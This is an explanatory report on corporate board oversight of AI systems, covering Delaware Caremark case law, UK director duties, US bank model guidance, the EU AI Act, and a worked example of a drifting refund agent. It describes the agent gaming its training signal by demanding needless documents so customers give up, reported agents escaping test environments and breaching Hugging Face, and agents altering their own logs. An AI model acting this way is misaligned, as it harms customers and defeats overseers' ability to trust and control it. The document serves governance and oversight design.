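Directors' modern duty of oversight comes from the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid doctors who sent it patients, and prosecutors considered some of those payments illegal. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay about $250 million in all. Shareholders brought a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. They argued that the directors should have supervised employees better.

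In 1963 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that directors needn't run a "corporate system of espionage" without some cause for suspicion. William Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, concluded that even without such cause, directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reporting system designed to give executives and the board timely and accurate information. The board decides how detailed that system should be. Caremark's board had an ethics committee, an internal audit plan and an outside auditor who had found no material weaknesses in the company's controls. Allen thought the claims against the directors were extremely weak and approved a modest settlement.

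The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), and judges now recognize two ways directors can fail it. Directors fail if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they don't learn of problems that need their attention. Either way, they are liable only if they knew they weren't doing their duty.

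The Delaware Supreme Court's ruling in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made clear that directors' effort to oversee a company has to cover the risks most central to its business. Blue Bell, the company in the case, made little except ice cream. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread through its factories, and three people died. Managers had received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the shareholder who sued, none of these results reached the board, although an executive told directors that an outside sanitation audit "went well". The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule about which safety reports executives had to pass on.

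Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that executives regularly briefed them on operations. The court held that this showed only that managers followed routine rules. Food safety was "essential and mission critical" to Blue Bell, so the board had to try to set up its own system to monitor it. By the same reasoning, a supplier's ISO certificate and occasional updates from executives wouldn't amount to board oversight of an AI system.

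The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied this to the 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months. On the facts alleged, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks. What the directors heard about the 737 MAX mostly concerned production, certification and revenue. Attendance at their first call after the first crash was optional, and in February 2019, weeks before the second crash, they decided to delay their investigation. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found both kinds of failure sufficiently alleged, because the board had no safety oversight before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two.

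Executives owe a similar duty. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders accused the company's head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of sexual harassment among staff while committing it himself. The court ruled that officers must try to obtain the information they need for their job, and must deal with red flags or report them upwards. The duty usually covers only an officer's own area, though an especially serious red flag might oblige an officer to report a problem in another area. The duty to oversee the refund agent would fall most obviously on the head of customer service.

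### Why directors seldom lose

Shareholders have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. In these cases, bad faith means intentionally neglecting a duty or consciously disregarding it. Delaware also lets a company's charter protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

Because the claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to bring it. To sue without the board's approval, shareholders must also, before any trial, give specific facts that cast doubt on the board's ability to decide impartially, such as facts showing that most directors would probably be liable themselves. The claims against Boeing's officers failed at this step. Shareholders can ask for company records before suing, and in the Blue Bell case the board's minutes were powerful evidence because they hardly mentioned food safety.

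Judges don't treat a poor reporting system as proof of bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court recounts that a lower court dismissed an oversight claim against General Motors' directors in 2015, although the company's conduct had led to customers' deaths. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders objected that it should have been better. In *Stone v. Ritter*, a bank had paid $50 million because employees failed to follow a law against financial crime. The oversight claim against its directors failed too, because the board had put considerable resources into compliance.

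A disappointing response to a warning usually isn't bad faith either. In late 2018, Fairhurst joined other McDonald's executives in writing a new harassment policy and training staff. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the oversight claim against him for the period before that response but wouldn't infer that he had consciously ignored the problem afterward. The law firm Goodwin (2023) reports that about five weeks after this ruling, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had also responded to the warnings.

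Allen defended the high bar by arguing that a lower one would make capable people less willing to join boards, and that the remaining risk of liability would still encourage directors to do the job properly. The opposing argument is that directors can meet such a test with a monitoring system that works badly, and then face no liability for the harm it misses. Both arguments have force, but the courts have consistently favoured Allen's.

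Even the famous defeats for directors were early rulings that let a case continue on unproven allegations. Such cases can still be expensive to settle, as with the Boeing suit, which JD Supra reports settled for $237.5 million. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* associates these claims with egregious facts after an extreme corporate trauma. A self-learning system that wrongs thousands of people by small amounts may never produce a single event of that kind.

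### The refund agent in court

A judge would probably first consider how much the refund agent matters to the company. Suppose wrongful refusals rise from 1% to 2% of 10,000 weekly claims and the average refund is $50. Customers lose an extra $5,000 a week, or $260,000 a year. That is serious for them but hardly central to a large retailer. If its board had a working system for monitoring the company's main risks, leaving the refund agent out of that system probably wouldn't be bad faith.

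A company whose only product is a refund agent, sold to hundreds of shops, is much closer to Blue Bell. Suppose its board has no committee responsible for the agent's decisions, never sets aside time to discuss them, and sees only the number of cases closed without a follow-up, which is the agent's training signal. Directors would learn about as little about customers' refunds from that number as Boeing's directors learned about safety from production figures. Shareholders could plausibly argue that the board had made no attempt to oversee the company's most important risk.

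Suppose this board had asked for quarterly accuracy figures, and accuracy stayed at 96% while the agent began to refuse quiet customers and pay insistent ones. The suit would probably still fail, because the directors had tried to monitor the agent, even though they chose an inadequate measurement. A board can therefore meet its legal duty with reports that would never reveal goal drift.

Directors fail in the second way only if they knew about a problem. One alarm from the weekly audit wouldn't prove much, because chance alone triggers one in about 2% of weeks. But chance would produce three or more alarms in only about one in 32,000 four-week periods. Suppose executives told the board about three alarms in a month and explained that the agent was refusing refunds the law required. If the minutes of the next three meetings recorded no questions or decisions about it, shareholders would have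 the beginnings of a case.

If the alarms never got past the head of customer service, a claim against the directors would be much weaker, unless the directors had deliberately avoided hearing about such problems. That executive should have acted on the alarms or reported them, but a claim against the executive would also need proof of bad faith. If the board ordered an inquiry that wrongly blamed unreadable receipts, a judge would probably see this as an honest mistake.

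Directors' legal risk also depends on the kind of error. Wrongful refusals may break consumer law, and most of the leading oversight cases concern lawbreaking or safety. If the agent had drifted towards paying people who were owed nothing, the company would mainly have lost money. Shareholders who sued Citigroup's directors over billions of dollars in subprime mortgage losses failed, partly because they didn't dispute that the bank had procedures for monitoring risk.

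All this is prediction, because no Delaware court seems to have ruled yet on whether directors properly oversaw an AI system. The Boeing case comes closest, because investigators found that the aircraft's automatic flight-control software contributed to the second crash, but that software didn't learn from use.

Companies have already lost cases over AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. If the refund agent wrongly refused a customer, that customer could likewise bring a claim against the retailer, even if no one could successfully sue its directors.

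### The UK's stricter standard

British directors can breach their duty through carelessness alone. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to act with the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person who has the knowledge and experience expected of someone in their role. Directors who know more must also use that knowledge, so a former machine-learning engineer on the retailer's board might have to notice that the training signal was poor.

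The best-known British case on supervision followed the collapse of Barings, a bank ruined by the unauthorised trades of one employee, Nick Leeson. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the High Court disqualified three former Barings directors from running companies. The judge held that directors may delegate work but must keep supervising it and understand the business well enough to do so. Leeson reported very large profits from supposedly low-risk trading, and his superiors should have asked how that was possible. A board that sees the refund agent's success rate climb every month has a similar reason to ask why.

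Under this standard, shareholders wouldn't have to show that the retailer's directors knew they were neglecting their duty. They would still need a court's permission to sue on the company's behalf, and would have to prove that the carelessness caused a loss. Such suits remain uncommon.

### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and to estimate how much money they might lose, and their supervisors have published guidance on controlling those models. The best-known version, SR 11-7, dates from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it in April of that year. Two other federal bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, issued the same guidance, which is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

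SR 26-2 describes two checks suited to a system that changes after release. Ongoing monitoring examines whether a model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. If the differences are large or persistent, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

The guidance also calls for effective challenge, the same standard the retailer's risk staff should meet. Internal audit should judge whether the bank's controls are rigorous and effective, and whether staff follow them. It generally shouldn't repeat the work of those who develop or test the models.

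Suppose a bank retrains its lending model every three months. Monitoring might show that applications from self-employed people have doubled. Outcomes analysis would show whether borrowers defaulted more often than the model had predicted, though perhaps not for a year. Someone providing effective challenge might point out that the bank has no repayment records for people it refused. If the model had begun to reject good borrowers, the default figures might still look excellent, just as the refund agent's figures improve when customers give up.

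The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The supplier may withhold the code and training data, but the bank should still learn how the model works, test it and monitor its results.

SR 26-2 does not cover the systems most like the refund agent. In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered, so the guidance could apply to a bank's self-updating lending model but would not apply to an agent that negotiates with customers. The regulators expect a bank to use its general risk management to decide how to control the excluded systems.

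The regulators can't enforce the guidance directly either. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

The role of directors has also become less prominent since 2011.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Sets the bank-wide approach with senior management and makes sure that model risk is within its tolerance | Has no stated part in the section on roles and responsibilities |
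| Review of models | At least once a year for each model | Depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes, and the data available |
| Internal audit | Reports findings on models to the board or its delegate | Judges whether controls are rigorous and effective |
| Generative and agentic AI | No specific provision | Excluded |

The more flexible timetable suits self-learning systems, which change at very different rates. But the new guidance contains less detail about the board, so a bank's directors have less idea of what to ask for, even though they still have their duties under company law. They could sensibly keep using the 2011 version as a checklist.

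Regulators may later say more about the excluded systems. In April 2026, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the regulators planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request invites comments but doesn't impose duties.

### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's binding duties apply mainly to high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, so they probably don't cover the refund agent. Both the company that provides a hiring tool and the employer that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer, have duties.

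Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the tool throughout its lifetime. The provider must have a written plan, collect and analyse performance data, and use the results to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements. If the provider retrains the tool every three months, making only changes approved in advance, it might collect the tool's error rates for men and women from employers after each release.

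Article 26 requires the employer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the tool works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The employer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, though six months of logs may be too little to investigate gradual drift. If it has reason to believe that using the tool as instructed presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. It therefore needs a fallback process for when the tool is suspended.

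Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring tool could therefore cause one without injuring anybody. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An employer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, then the authorities.

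These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a slow one. If a hiring tool becomes slightly less fair to women with each update, it may be unclear when the incident began or when the provider became aware of it. A threshold that the company sets in advance would make it easier to establish when the provider became aware.

Article 73 also forbids the provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes, unless it first informs the authorities. If the system learns continuously, the next scheduled update could destroy evidence. This is a strong reason to pause updates as soon as someone suspects a serious incident and to store the running version with its memory and logs.

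The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 26 along with other requirements, so it will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027. Articles 72 and 73 are in a separate chapter, but they seem to have little practical effect before then because they concern high-risk systems.

None of the three articles gives directors personal duties. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms. The rules could also affect the directors of a Delaware company that sells hiring tools in Europe. Once the rules apply, monitoring those tools will be a legal requirement central to the company's business, as food safety was for Blue Bell, and a board that receives no reports on it will be harder to defend.

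### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence". It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has no legal force for now, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

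The accord imposes nothing on a retailer that rents a model from one of these companies. It might matter more to the directors of the companies that signed. If shareholders sued them for failing to oversee their most advanced systems, the directors would struggle to argue that they hadn't thought the subject important enough for the board.

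## What should reach the board, and is there evidence that it helps?

Directors who want to catch goal drift have to ask for more than the law requires. A usable report states the intended objective and what has changed since the last meeting, and shows the training signal alongside an independent measure of the outcome. It also compares the current version with the reference version, lists the alarms and how people responded, and identifies what nobody measures.

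### A report on the refund agent

The invented report below covers a quarter in which the retailer retrained the refund agent monthly. The first update came in the first week.

| Item | This quarter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | Grant every refund owed and no others | Unchanged |
| Changes | Three retrainings; same supplier model; 60 new memory notes | All within the approved plan |
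| Training signal: cases closed with no follow-up | 90.5% | 90.0% last quarter |
| Independent outcome: owed refunds that customers received | 91.2% | 96.0% last quarter; board's minimum 94% |
| Wrongful refusals among audited decisions | 1.0% | 1.0% last quarter |
| Requests for another document on 1,000 stored claims | 35% | 10% for the reference version |
| Alarms | Document requests above the limit in all 13 weeks | Customer service blamed unreadable receipts and changed nothing |
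| Not measured | Customers who never start a claim; changes to the supplier's hidden instructions | |

The share of customers who received the refund they were owed fell from 96% to 91.2%, but a director who saw only the training signal and the audited decisions would think the agent was doing slightly better than before. Reviewers found the fall by following 2,000 randomly chosen claims to the end. Of the 500 customers who were owed a refund, 456 got it. With a sample of that size, the true share probably lies between 89% and 94%, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

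The agent has changed. Both versions received the same stored claims with the same receipts, and the current version asked for another document three and a half times as often. The quality of receipts, which customer service gave as the explanation, therefore cannot account for the difference.

The retailer handles about 130,000 claims a quarter. If one in four of those customers is owed a refund, another 1,560 people went without their money, and at $50 each they lost $78,000. The board should have the retailer return to the reference version, remove the notes that the faulty versions wrote, suspend retraining and find the customers who gave up. It should also ask for a training signal that doesn't count an unanswered request for a document as a success. These steps are the same whether or not this is goal drift, so directors don't need to settle that first.

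The row that lists what nobody measures matters most when everything else looks fine. Before the retailer began tracking claims to the end, that row would have included customers who gave up before a decision, and a director could have asked how many there were.

### What to delegate between meetings

In this example, about 120 customers a week lost their refunds while the board waited for its next meeting.

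The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) guide *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025) accepts that directors can struggle to keep up with AI on a quarterly schedule, and suggests monthly or even fortnightly reports where necessary. More frequent reports would help with an agent that the retailer retrains monthly. But if the agent is updated every five hours, a fortnightly report still covers 67 versions, and directors can't usefully judge them one by one.

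The board can instead approve the rules that other people and software follow when approving updates. It would continue to set limits and keep the final say over the intended objective and the training signal. The head of customer service could then release any update that stayed within the approved plan and passed the release gate, unless risk staff blocked it. JD Supra's *Red Flags Everywhere!* similarly advises companies to name an accountable executive, write down each department's responsibilities and define escalation paths explicitly. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) includes model degradation among the problems that need a credible escalation route.

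An escalation trigger is a threshold, set in advance, that obliges someone to report, restrict or stop the system. The retailer might use these:

| Trigger | Required response | Who must hear |
|---|---|---|
| Nine or more wrongful refusals in a weekly audit | Reviewers check more decisions within three days | Head of risk |
| Two such alarms within four weeks | Return to the reference version and suspend updates | Chair of the board's risk committee, within a day |
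| Document requests above the limit for two weeks | Compare versions on stored claims; roll back if the agent has changed | Head of risk |
| Fewer than 94% of owed refunds paid | Roll back and find the affected customers | Whole risk committee, at a special meeting |
| A payment above the limit, or an agent altering its own logs | Stop the agent | Committee chair, the same day |

The first trigger goes off by chance about once a year, so it leads only to more checking. The second goes off by chance in about one four-week period in 400, which is rare enough to justify a rollback without debate. But if wrongful refusals doubled, the second trigger would go off within four weeks only 54% of the time, so the retailer can't rely on it alone. In the example, it probably wouldn't have gone off, because the fault didn't affect the decisions that reviewers audited. The third trigger would have stopped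 the harm after about two weeks, with 240 customers affected instead of 1,560.

Only the board or its committee should be able to change these thresholds. Otherwise the executive whom an alarm embarrasses can raise the limit.

The manager on duty and the head of risk should each be able to roll back or stop the agent without asking anyone, but both should have to approve a restart. Stopping the agent would send about 1,400 claims a day to the fallback process, whereas the fault in the example deprived about 17 customers a day of their refunds. For slow drift, rolling back to the reference version is usually better because it keeps claims moving. A full stop makes sense when the agent is making unauthorized payments, or when people no longer trust the reference version either.

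Not all executives expect to need such powers. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports an IBM survey about what companies will need by 2027 to manage agents that act without approval at each step. In the survey, 32% of executives chose defined thresholds for escalating to a human, and 29% chose the ability to halt agents immediately across the whole company.

The retailer should also record when each trigger went off and when each person heard about it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI that September to ask when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether anyone had rejected or failed to act on the committee's recommendations. Directors of any company should be able to answer both questions from their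 own records.

### How bad news gets lost

Triggers work only if people report honestly when one goes off. The retailer trains the agent to close cases with no follow-up, and if the head of customer service earns a bonus for the same result, that executive may have a financial reason not to report.

A warning can be lost on its way to the board even when everyone is honest. A reviewer might tell a supervisor that customers are giving up, the supervisor might mention "some friction" to a manager, and the manager might leave it out of a crowded summary. If a warning has to pass through three people and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the board 51% of the time. Adding a separate route to the board that works 80% of the time raises this to 90%, if the two routes fail independently.

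Sandlin and colleagues warn against "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. A board can avoid this by letting the heads of risk and internal audit meet the committee without executives present, put items on its agenda and send it warnings between meetings. The committee would also have to approve their appointment, pay and dismissal, because a head of risk whom the chief executive can fire at will has little independence.

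Lower-level staff also need a way to report problems, since the reviewers who read claims are likely to be the first to notice needless document requests. The law may not protect them if they do. California's AI safety law protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The retailer can write its own broader policy that covers contractors, lets anyone report to the committee and forbids retaliation.

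### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagree about whether the company punished them for misconduct or for safety work. On 1 October 2026 the company confirmed it had parted ways with them. OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed violations of its information policies and uncovered a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

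Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed a safety programme.

The three replied a week later in an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking information to a news outlet about OpenAI's newest models, and they say they believe they dealt with outsiders only as their jobs required. Each also responded to more specific points:

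- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job".
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
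- Wang says the reason OpenAI gave was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had permission for recruiting work and later asked the IT department to remove the access, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI responded on 9 October that the three researchers had broken clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. According to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), OpenAI hasn't disclosed specific reasons and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

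Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, because OpenAI has published no evidence and the researchers have an obvious interest in having their account believed. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break an information rule while doing useful safety work.

A board can still learn from the dispute without deciding who is right. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was writing its policies for the investigation while the work was under way, and they ask the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If a company writes those rules before an investigation, staff know what they may share and the company can more easily prove a real breach. The researchers also mention a rumoured allegation about a board-level memo, which they say nobody raised with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

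They addressed their letter to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, among others, but only after they had lost their jobs. A committee can do more if it hears from staff earlier. If the head of customer service wants to dismiss the reviewer who reported the refund agent's needless requests, the retailer could first require someone independent of customer service to examine the evidence and hear the reviewer. If the reviewer has misused customers' data, the dismissal can go ahead, and colleagues have less reason to think the reviewer was dismissed for the warning.

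The researchers say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Nobody has published a measurement of that effect, but it wouldn't depend on OpenAI's motives, because employees who don't know why three colleagues lost their jobs may decide it is safer to say nothing.

### A dedicated committee or the full board?

Directors disagree about where AI oversight belongs. A dedicated committee has more time for it, can meet at short notice and gives risk staff a specific person to call, but the other directors may stop paying attention. Sandlin and colleagues allow for a technology committee but insist that a board can't rely on the competence of one committee or one director.

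They also give each existing committee a role. For example, the audit committee would include AI in the company's general risk controls, and the pay committee would examine targets and incentives. For the refund agent, the pay committee might notice that the head of customer service earns a bonus for raising the training signal, which a committee that looked only at technology could easily miss.

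OpenAI's board has had a dedicated committee since 2024. It began with four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and made recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* describes how it was later reformed under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, with the power to stop a model's release over safety concerns.

Even a committee with that power depends on what the company notices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It also says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations,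 which concern models under test, not a deployed product. They also don't establish what the committee knew. But if OpenAI's account is correct, the company couldn't have told the committee about the attack while it was happening.

The choice of committee probably matters less than whether some group of directors has the task in writing, sets aside time for it and receives the right figures. For the retailer, an existing risk committee should be enough. A company that sells only refund agents has a much stronger case for a separate committee, though the full board should still set the objective and the limits.

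### Expert directors or outside advisers?

Boards also differ in how they get technical knowledge. JD Supra's *Recent Developments for Directors* (2026) reports that many both recruit directors with AI skills and consult outside experts.

A director with AI expertise attends every meeting, has a vote and can question an executive's answer on the spot. But the other directors may defer to that person on all AI questions, and technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Sandlin and colleagues want every director to have a basic understanding of AI, and they advise boards to verify the credentials of anyone who claims to know more.

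An outside adviser can bring newer or more specialized skills, such as experience auditing AI agents. But advisers mostly answer the questions they are asked, and one hired by the head of customer service may hope for more work from that executive. The committee should therefore choose the adviser, as it would an outside auditor. Delaware law protects directors who rely on competent experts in good faith, but according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, this protection doesn't extend to blind reliance.

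Nada and Andrew Kakabadse write in Board Agenda that directors needn't become AI experts but must be able to explain in plain language why a decision was justified. They say boards give up their judgement in stages, first to the vendor that vouches for the system, then to the system itself, and finally to the compliance staff who confirm that the paperwork is complete. Each step seems reasonable, but by the end no director can defend the choices built into the system.

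That standard suggests that each of the retailer's directors should be able to explain how the share of cases closed without a follow-up could rise while fewer customers got their money. If only the expert can, the board depends on one person to notice the most important fault the agent is likely to develop.

### Can a system outgrow its approval?

A company can follow all of these procedures perfectly while the use or behaviour of the system they cover changes, as Erpenbach argued in *Board Oversight of AI* in July 2026. A tool that the board approved to support decisions may in practice make them, because employees sign off whatever it suggests. A company may start using a document-summarising model to rank documents. A supplier's update may change a system's behaviour while the files still refer to the original approval.

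Erpenbach proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still influences the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as the one the company approved. Important model updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software could each require the company to reconsider its approval. For example, the retailer's buyers might begin to use the refund agent's notes to decide which products to drop, a use nobody approved. The agent would be unchanged, but suppliers would now lose contracts because of its mistakes.

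A few months earlier, CLS Blue Sky Blog had put the emphasis elsewhere, describing the legal inquiry as "procedural rather than technological". On this view, a court asks whether directors made a sustained, good-faith effort to understand the system's role and had arrangements for validation and periodic review. It doesn't judge the quality of the algorithm.

The two positions differ less than they seem to. If directors have to understand the system's role, they need to know when that role changes, and they would learn this from Erpenbach's review. Erpenbach also concedes that approval workflows, audit trails and human oversight remain the foundation of responsible use, and wants to add to them rather than replace them.

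It is hard to decide which changes are important enough to reopen approval. Doing so for every update is impossible when a system changes every few hours, but executives who decide case by case may never reopen it at all. The retailer could decide in advance to reopen approval whenever the agent gains a new tool, begins to affect a new kind of decision, moves to another supplier's model, or differs from the reference version on more than 5% of stored claims.

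The review can also miss problems that arise while the system's role stays the same. In the quarterly report above, the refund agent was still deciding refunds for the same customers under the same legal duties. A reviewer who checked only its role would have found nothing wrong, although 1,560 more customers had gone unpaid. The retailer therefore also needs the independent outcome measure. Erpenbach supports the proposal with reasoning and examples but doesn't report a trial of it.

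### What the surveys measured

The NACD put this question to directors of public companies in 2025: "Which of the following activities relating to AI oversight has your board performed?" They could choose as many answers as applied, and 211 responded. Sandlin and colleagues report these results:

| Activity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Set aside agenda time to discuss AI | More than 62% |
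| Wrote AI oversight into committee charters | Just under 25% |
| Assessed how AI might disrupt the company | 23% |
| Audited where the company uses AI | 21% |
| Approved an annual budget for AI projects | Just over 11% |

None of these activities concerns drift. The audit comes closest, because a board can't ask whether a system has changed if it doesn't know that the company uses it. About 44 of the 211 respondents (21%) said their boards had done this audit. Even if the respondents were a random sample of directors, the margin of error on that percentage would be between five and six percentage points. The NACD, an association that trains directors, ran the survey.

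IBM's 2026 survey is much larger, covering more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Gibson reports that 98% said their organisations had assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, including 26% with a dedicated AI committee. That looks very different from the NACD's result, but the surveys covered different regions, and executives may count arrangements less formal than a written committee charter.

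IBM also asked about incidents, which included agent failures, data exposures, wrong decisions by AI and security breaches. In the past year, 80% of executives had seen one reach the board or the most senior executives. Only 40% of those organisations cited a change to AI governance policy in response, so about 48% of all the organisations had an incident that reached this level and cited no such change. Some may not have needed a policy change, since a rollback can deal with a single bad update. But 54% acknowledged gaps or limits in how they cover AI from suppliers and partners, and only 21% continuously monitored the risk from other companies' AI.

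IBM sells AI systems and software for governing them, so it benefits if executives worry about these gaps. Its figures also combine the board with senior management, so we can't tell how many incidents directors heard about.

Both surveys are reasonable evidence of what companies say they do, but neither tests whether board oversight catches drift. Their findings are consistent with the view in *Board Oversight and Artificial Intelligence* (Geltzer, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) that only a minority of boards have formal frameworks or clear measures for overseeing AI.

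### What would show that oversight works?

It would be hard to tell whether AI committees help by surveying companies with and without them. Companies with committees might have fewer incidents even if the committees contributed nothing, because careful companies may be more likely both to form a committee and to test their systems well. They might also have more incidents even if the committees helped, since companies often form them after something has gone wrong, and a good committee may uncover incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

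An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign directors to receive either the full report above or one with only the refund agent's training signal and the accuracy of its decisions. A difference in how many directors called for a rollback would show the effect of the extra figures, but not whether a real warning would reach the board.

The retailer can test that part itself with a drill. Someone outside customer service repeats the auditor's test with a planted fault and measures how long the warning takes to reach the committee chair. Only that person and one director should know about the drill beforehand. If the warning never reaches the chair, the retailer can trace where it stopped.

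A few successful drills shouldn't reassure directors too much. If one warning in three gets lost, the retailer will still pass four drills in a row about 20% of the time. The drills also test only faults that someone thought to plant, and people may report an artificial fault more readily than one that threatens their manager's bonus.
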